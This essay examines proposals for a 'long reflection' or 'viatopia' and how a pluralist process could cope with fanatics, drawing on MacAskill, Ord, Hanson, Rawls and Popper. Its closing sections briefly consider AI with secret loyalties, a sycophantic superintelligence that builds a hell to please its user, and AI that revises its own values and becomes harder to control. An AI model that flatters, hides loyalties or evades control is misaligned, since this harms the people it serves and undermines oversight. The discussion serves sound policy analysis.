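Aristotle thought hard about ethics and still defended slavery. MacAskill concludes from cases like this that we probably hold beliefs our descendants will find just as appalling. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects interviews from 2018 in which MacAskill imagined ten billion people spending 10,000 years on the question of what has value before anyone settled the stars. Ten thousand years is to a billion years about what seven hours are to a human life. AI could supply arguments, but MacAskill wanted people to make the judgments. He thought it would be reckless to tell an AI to work out what is right and do it.

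In *The Precipice*, Ord describes three stages. Humanity first reaches "existential security", a lasting low risk of extinction or other permanent ruin. It then reflects, perhaps for centuries, and only afterward sets out to achieve its potential. Ord compares the middle stage to the Renaissance, since ordinary life and most kinds of progress would continue. People would need to be confident about the broad shape of what they wanted before each step that might lock in the future, but they wouldn't have to settle every question first.

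MacAskill now prefers the more general idea of a viatopia. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines this as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future", and treats the long reflection as one form it could take. A society can improve its prospects without knowing its final goal, just as lost travelers can head for higher ground without knowing where to go. MacAskill borrows the political philosopher John Rawls's term "primary goods", meaning things that rational people want whatever else they want. For a society, these might include wealth, scientific knowledge and the ability to avoid war.

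A theocrat could want some items on MacAskill's list. He would have less use for others, such as keeping many different futures possible and encouraging people to reflect on their values, because he thinks God has already revealed which future to aim for. Viatopia is therefore less neutral than the comparison with lost travelers seeking higher ground suggests.

### Hanson's objection

Hanson argued against the long reflection in a 2021 post, *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*. He said that irreversible change is common, because many small choices add up within decades to changes that are impractical to undo. Preventing this for centuries would take far more control than preventing nuclear war or pandemics, and whoever had that control would amount to a world government. He added that people would get used to a static world and might come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required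 a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it forever.

In a 2026 comment on Wei Dai's post *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord replied that Hanson was attacking a straw man. He said that he and MacAskill wanted to delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy, and had not proposed banning all new technology until the reflection was over. Ord also didn't want a formal structure for the discussion, since moral progress over the past three thousand years had happened without one.

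This is a good answer to the objection that reflection would freeze society. But even a narrow ban would have to hold everywhere, for centuries, against whoever had the most to gain by breaking it. A ban on superintelligence would also get harder to enforce as chips and algorithms improved. When a reader asked how this could work without a totalitarian world government, MichaelA replied that humanity may have to solve much the same problem to survive. That may be true, but the long reflection would then have all the dangers of that solution.

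Ord's answer also doesn't restrict ordinary cultural change, so a creed could slowly win during the reflection if its followers converted people or had more children. One commenter on Hanson's post worried that the ideas best at spreading would come to dominate. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the host asked MacAskill whether another thousand years might undo moral progress that we owe to luck. MacAskill replied that moral progress isn't a random walk, because many forces act on what people believe.

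Dai doubts that more time is enough. He thinks people are bad at philosophy, don't realize how bad they are, and are easy to manipulate. He would therefore expect humanity to become secure only after it had mostly corrected these flaws, whereas Ord would deal with the urgent dangers first. EA Forum's *Long reflection* records a related criticism that the two stages can't be separated, because reducing risk already forces people to give up some options. A treaty banning dangerous AI, for example, has to specify who may inspect whose computers, and that decision could shape politics for as long as the treaty lasts.

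### Who may take part

Suppose humanity did become secure enough to begin. It would face a dilemma with three premises:

1. A fair process includes everyone.
2. Some participants reject its purpose and would end it if they could.
3. Excluding them imposes one view of reason on all, which is itself universalizing.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* treats equal representation for all living people as the natural starting point. More viewpoints should expose more errors, and people who took part have more reason to accept the result. If only a few participants found the right answer, they could still get much of what they wanted through moral trade. Althaus and colleagues doubt that these arguments apply to fanatics, who have stopped looking for the truth and may see every trade as a betrayal.

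Fanatics may have more to contribute to the long reflection than people who would exclude them assume. Even someone who is hopeless at reconsidering his own views can force others to reconsider theirs. A debate about slavery in 1850 that admitted only moderate and flexible people would have excluded John Brown and many other abolitionists, while including many people who were willing to let slavery continue for decades.

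No one knows how many people would try to end the process. In the World Values Survey, most Iranians and Pakistanis agreed that "the only acceptable religion is my religion". Plenty of people who believe this live peacefully beside neighbors of other faiths and would be happy to argue with them. But the second premise holds if even a few people would try to end the process and had enough power to do so.

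The third premise also counts somewhat against the planners themselves. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, accuses MacAskill and the movement around him of claiming the authority to legislate for humanity without its consent. Designing a process in which evidence is supposed to change people's minds also means siding against anyone who thinks revelation is final. But exclusion comes in degrees. Althaus and colleagues note that everyone can be heard in a process that still limits which outcomes are permitted. Excluding people from the discussion is much harder to defend than denying them the power to silence others.

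### Popper and Rawls

The philosopher Karl Popper described the paradox of tolerance in a note to *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He argued that if a society tolerates everyone without limit, intolerant people will eventually destroy its tolerance. Popper thought it most unwise to ban intolerant opinions as long as argument and public opinion could keep them in check, though many people quote him in support of such bans. He thought a tolerant society should claim the right to use force against people who refuse to argue and teach their followers to answer arguments with fists or pistols.

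Germany's Constitutional Court has applied a similar distinction. In 2017 it found that the far-right National Democratic Party wanted to abolish the democratic order, but refused to ban it because it had no realistic chance of succeeding. Algeria shows the danger of acting against a movement that is about to win. In January 1992 the army canceled an election that the Islamic Salvation Front was winning. Some of the party's leaders had denounced democracy, so fear of the party was reasonable, but the civil war that followed killed perhaps 150,000 people.

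Rawls took up the same question in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He thought an intolerant sect has no right to complain when others deny it the liberty it would deny them, but that others may restrict the sect only if they have good reason to think their own liberty is in danger. He hoped that living in a free society would gradually win many of the sect's members over to tolerance.

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls distinguished reasonable doctrines from unreasonable ones. Reasonable people offer others fair terms and keep to them if the others do. They also accept that honest, intelligent people will disagree about the deepest questions, because the evidence is hard to weigh. A Catholic who thinks there is no salvation outside the Church can hold a reasonable doctrine, as long as he won't use the state to enforce it. In Nozick's terms, Rawls would let in the missionary utopian and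 restrain the imperialistic one. He wrote that a society has the task of containing unreasonable doctrines "like war and disease".

Critics have pointed out that Rawls's view is circular. He wanted political rules that all reasonable people could accept, but he counted people as reasonable partly because they accept the idea behind such rules. The philosopher David Estlund argued that any sect could do the same by declaring that only its own members' consent matters. A liberal has to reply that the liberal standard, unlike the sect's, is correct. The third premise of the dilemma is therefore true, since even the most tolerant version of the reflection would hold some people to a standard they reject.

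Some of these standards are still better than others. A rule against forcing others to obey your creed governs much less of life than the creed would, and it leaves the people it restrains free to keep arguing for it.

Popper and Rawls both assumed that a society could wait to act until an intolerant group became dangerous. Waiting may not work for permanent choices, because a group that looked harmless could launch a few spacecraft and soon be beyond anyone's reach. But restricting people long before they do anything wrong means judging them by their beliefs, and many harmless believers would suffer. It is safer to restrict a few dangerous acts from the beginning, for everyone.

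### Equal shares, then trade

In 2018 MacAskill suggested dividing the universe among the ten billion or so people alive, perhaps a thousand galaxies each, and letting them trade. He hoped that well-informed people with plenty of time would converge on the right view if there was one, but he wasn't sure this was the best process.

If the estimate of 500 million to 1 billion fanatics is right, such a division would give them 5–10% of the universe, a far larger share than clearly fanatical governments have of the world economy today. Many fanatics would probably hand their shares to their leaders, who could govern that territory as they liked and use it to threaten everyone else.

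Trade might make this worse. Suppose 1,000 people each have one unit to spend. Spending it on a private project gives the owner a value of 1, while spending it on a shared goal gives everyone 0.01. Nobody acting alone would fund the shared goal, but if all 1,000 agreed to, each would get 10. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* reports that spreading power and helping people coordinate led to more spending on shared goals in most of the models it examined. It also warns that people might share a bad goal, such as sadism. For example, a million believers who each cared only slightly about punishing heretics could together fund a hell that none would fund alone.

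A minority that mainly wanted land of its own could easily accept these terms, which are far better than it could get by fighting. One that couldn't tolerate unbelief anywhere might accept them as a first step. Stronger groups have more reason to refuse. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* points out that the intuition that everyone deserves an equal say fits badly with how compromises work. In Fearon's model, for example, a country that would probably win a war won't settle for a share proportional to its population.

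### Supermajority rules

Ord suggested that a large supermajority should have to approve any choice that would close off many others. This would stop a minority from imposing its creed on everyone but would also let a minority block decisions. Blocking a decision under a two-thirds rule takes more than a third of the votes, so fanatics would need many allies, but a tenth of humanity could block one if approval required more than 90%.

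Poland tried an extreme version in which, from 1652, a single member of parliament could end a session and cancel everything it had passed. Neighboring powers bribed members to block reforms, and by 1795 those powers had divided up the whole country. Fanatics could similarly sell their votes for concessions, and might accept the rule for that reason or because they expected to become the majority.

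This prospect makes it important who may take part. MacAskill proposed in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that international rules might prevent any country from becoming so populous that its culture could dominate others. But such rules would seem like persecution to people who consider large families a duty. If digital minds could vote, whoever made the most digital copies of believers would win the vote.

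Supermajorities can be intolerant too. Forethought warns that most people might ban the things that turn out to be best. It compares this to the criminalization of MDMA and psychedelics, which a hedonist might consider a ban on the best goods money can buy. A supermajority rule would make such a ban hard to pass and equally hard to repeal.

### A short list of forbidden acts

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* proposes that any founding charter for settling space forbid deliberately inflicting extreme, involuntary suffering on any sentient being. Most religious believers could accept this, since their traditions leave punishment in hell to God. A strict sect could still live by its own law and try to convert everyone else. The rule would exclude only people who insist on torturing someone, and under almost any moral view they have no good claim to be included.

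A determined minority might sign and then dispute what the words mean, claiming that its victims had consented or that digital minds don't feel anything. It might also demand additions to the list, such as blasphemy, and groups would then have reason to fight over the power to amend it.

Enforcement is the bigger problem. More than 170 states have joined the 1984 convention against torture, but members can opt out of its procedure for investigating systematic torture, as China and Saudi Arabia have. If settled star systems are as easy to defend as MacAskill thinks, nobody could enforce the rule from outside once settlers had left, so each expedition would have to carry AI that refused to break it. A fanatic who said they accepted the rule would probably object to carrying the AI. Others might object too, because whoever designed the AI could add rules of their own.

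### Agreements that expire

Thomas Jefferson told James Madison that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, because "the earth belongs always to the living generation". Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) applies the idea to AI and space. MacAskill's example is Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members first signed interim agreements, then replaced them with definitive ones about nine years later. Because the first terms were temporary, other countries were more willing to join an American-led project. *Why viatopia is important* describes MacAskill's similar idea of a global constitutional convention that its members keep extending as they find more questions to consider.

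Even a fanatic can sign a temporary agreement without giving up anything sacred, much as Hamas could offer a truce, but he can also use the time to prepare for what comes after. For example, the US Constitution prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808. South Carolina reopened the trade in 1803, and ships brought about 40,000 captives to Charleston before the protection expired. Congress banned the trade as soon as it could, so the expiry date helped the slave trade's opponents in the end. As an expiry date approaches, a side that expects to grow weaker could also have the motive for war that Powell described.

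The parties would also have to decide what happens to a temporary ban, such as one on torture or on settling space, if they can't agree on renewing it. If the ban lapsed, anyone who wanted to break it would only need to prevent an agreement, but if it continued automatically, it would in effect be permanent.

### Waiting to settle space

Delaying space settlement would keep every group within reach of the others while they talked. Ord has calculated that humanity could wait up to millions of years before losing an appreciable part of the universe. Forethought suggests making travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement, or permitting it only for verified scientific purposes. The rule could take effect once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. MacAskill thinks such a clause might get into a treaty now without much resistance, because few governments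 expect rapid settlement. But governments might ignore it later, when they realized what they had given up.

A group that cares only about a holy land on Earth could accept a delay in space settlement and lose almost nothing. So could a weak expansionist group that wanted time to catch up. A leading power would give up the most. Any group might secretly launch a ship, and if the first to arrive kept what it found, one successful launch could be worth more than everything the group would lose on Earth as punishment. The delay would therefore require someone to watch every launch site and factory for as long as it lasted. If whoever did the watching became a tyrant, the delay would make the tyranny worse, because nobody could escape by leaving Earth.

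### What people could do sooner

None of these designs would help if someone seized control before people could adopt one. Several safeguards could reduce that risk now, although each gives someone power they could misuse.

To prevent coups, Forethought recommends training AI to obey the law and refuse to help anyone seize power, testing it for secret loyalties, and buying military AI from several suppliers. These measures protect whoever holds office lawfully, including leaders who don't deserve protection. Hitler acquired most of his power through laws and decrees, and an AI that only checked whether an order was legal might have helped him. In 1974, by contrast, Portuguese officers broke the law to overthrow a dictatorship, and the country became a democracy. Rules against coups are therefore safest where voters can still remove the government. A faction that expected the rules to keep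 it out of power forever might also attempt a coup before they took effect.

Limiting access to computing power could keep advanced AI from fanatical states for longer. Althaus and colleagues compare chips to uranium, because controlling uranium helped limit nuclear weapons to nine states. The comparison leaves out that the states restricting chips also want to win the AI race. Export controls could help the United States dominate other countries. MacAskill worries that even a democracy could become autocratic once it no longer needed its people's labor. He would like other democracies to make more of the world's chips so that they keep some bargaining power.

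Such controls can also provoke the war they are meant to prevent. In July 1941 the United States tried to restrain Japan's conquests by freezing its assets, which cut off most of its oil. Japan's leaders decided to attack before their reserves ran out. MacAskill suggests that a leading country could calm its rivals by promising to share power and wealth, since a guaranteed 80% of an enormous total is much better than an 80% chance of all of it. Such a promise would appeal to people whose wants are limited, but not to a fanatic who cares only about total victory.

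Protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, would stop a fanatical regime from stealing an AI it couldn't build itself. Althaus and colleagues cite a RAND analysis that found AI companies unprepared for the most capable state attackers. They also recall Klaus Fuchs, who gave the Soviet Union detailed designs for the atomic bomb despite the Manhattan Project's strict security. His spying helped Stalin, but it also shortened the period in which only one country had the bomb. If rivals can't steal the leading AI, the leader's advantage may grow faster, which gives rivals more reason to attack while they can. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to notice a plot within the company. Forethought therefore wants security that restricts senior executives as well as spies.

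The last safeguard is the AI's own character. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* warns that an extremely sycophantic superintelligence might build a heaven and a hell because its user expected them to exist. A less sycophantic AI could still tell a ruler every day that he was right. Althaus and colleagues want developers to train AI to be truthful, compassionate and moderate, and to test it for fanatical traits before release. They oppose removing books like *Mein Kampf* from the training data, partly because an AI has to understand a fanatical belief to argue against it.

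If AI pushed its users toward its developer's morality, a few companies could spread one set of values to most of humanity. Governments that saw this as missionary work would have good reason to ban those companies' models and build obedient ones. MacAskill thinks it would be safer to give AI good ways of revising its moral views than to give it fixed ones, because even a somewhat mistaken method can be used to correct itself, whereas mistaken doctrine tends to become entrenched. But he doubts that companies will do this, since they want predictable models that avoid controversy. An AI that can revise its own values might also be harder for people to control.

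An AI could answer a believer's questions honestly, explain the strongest arguments within his own tradition, and leave him to decide what to believe. It would refuse to help him torture or conquer anyone. Many believers could accept such an adviser. The theocrat probably couldn't, and if he controlled the training, he would replace it with one that agreed with him.
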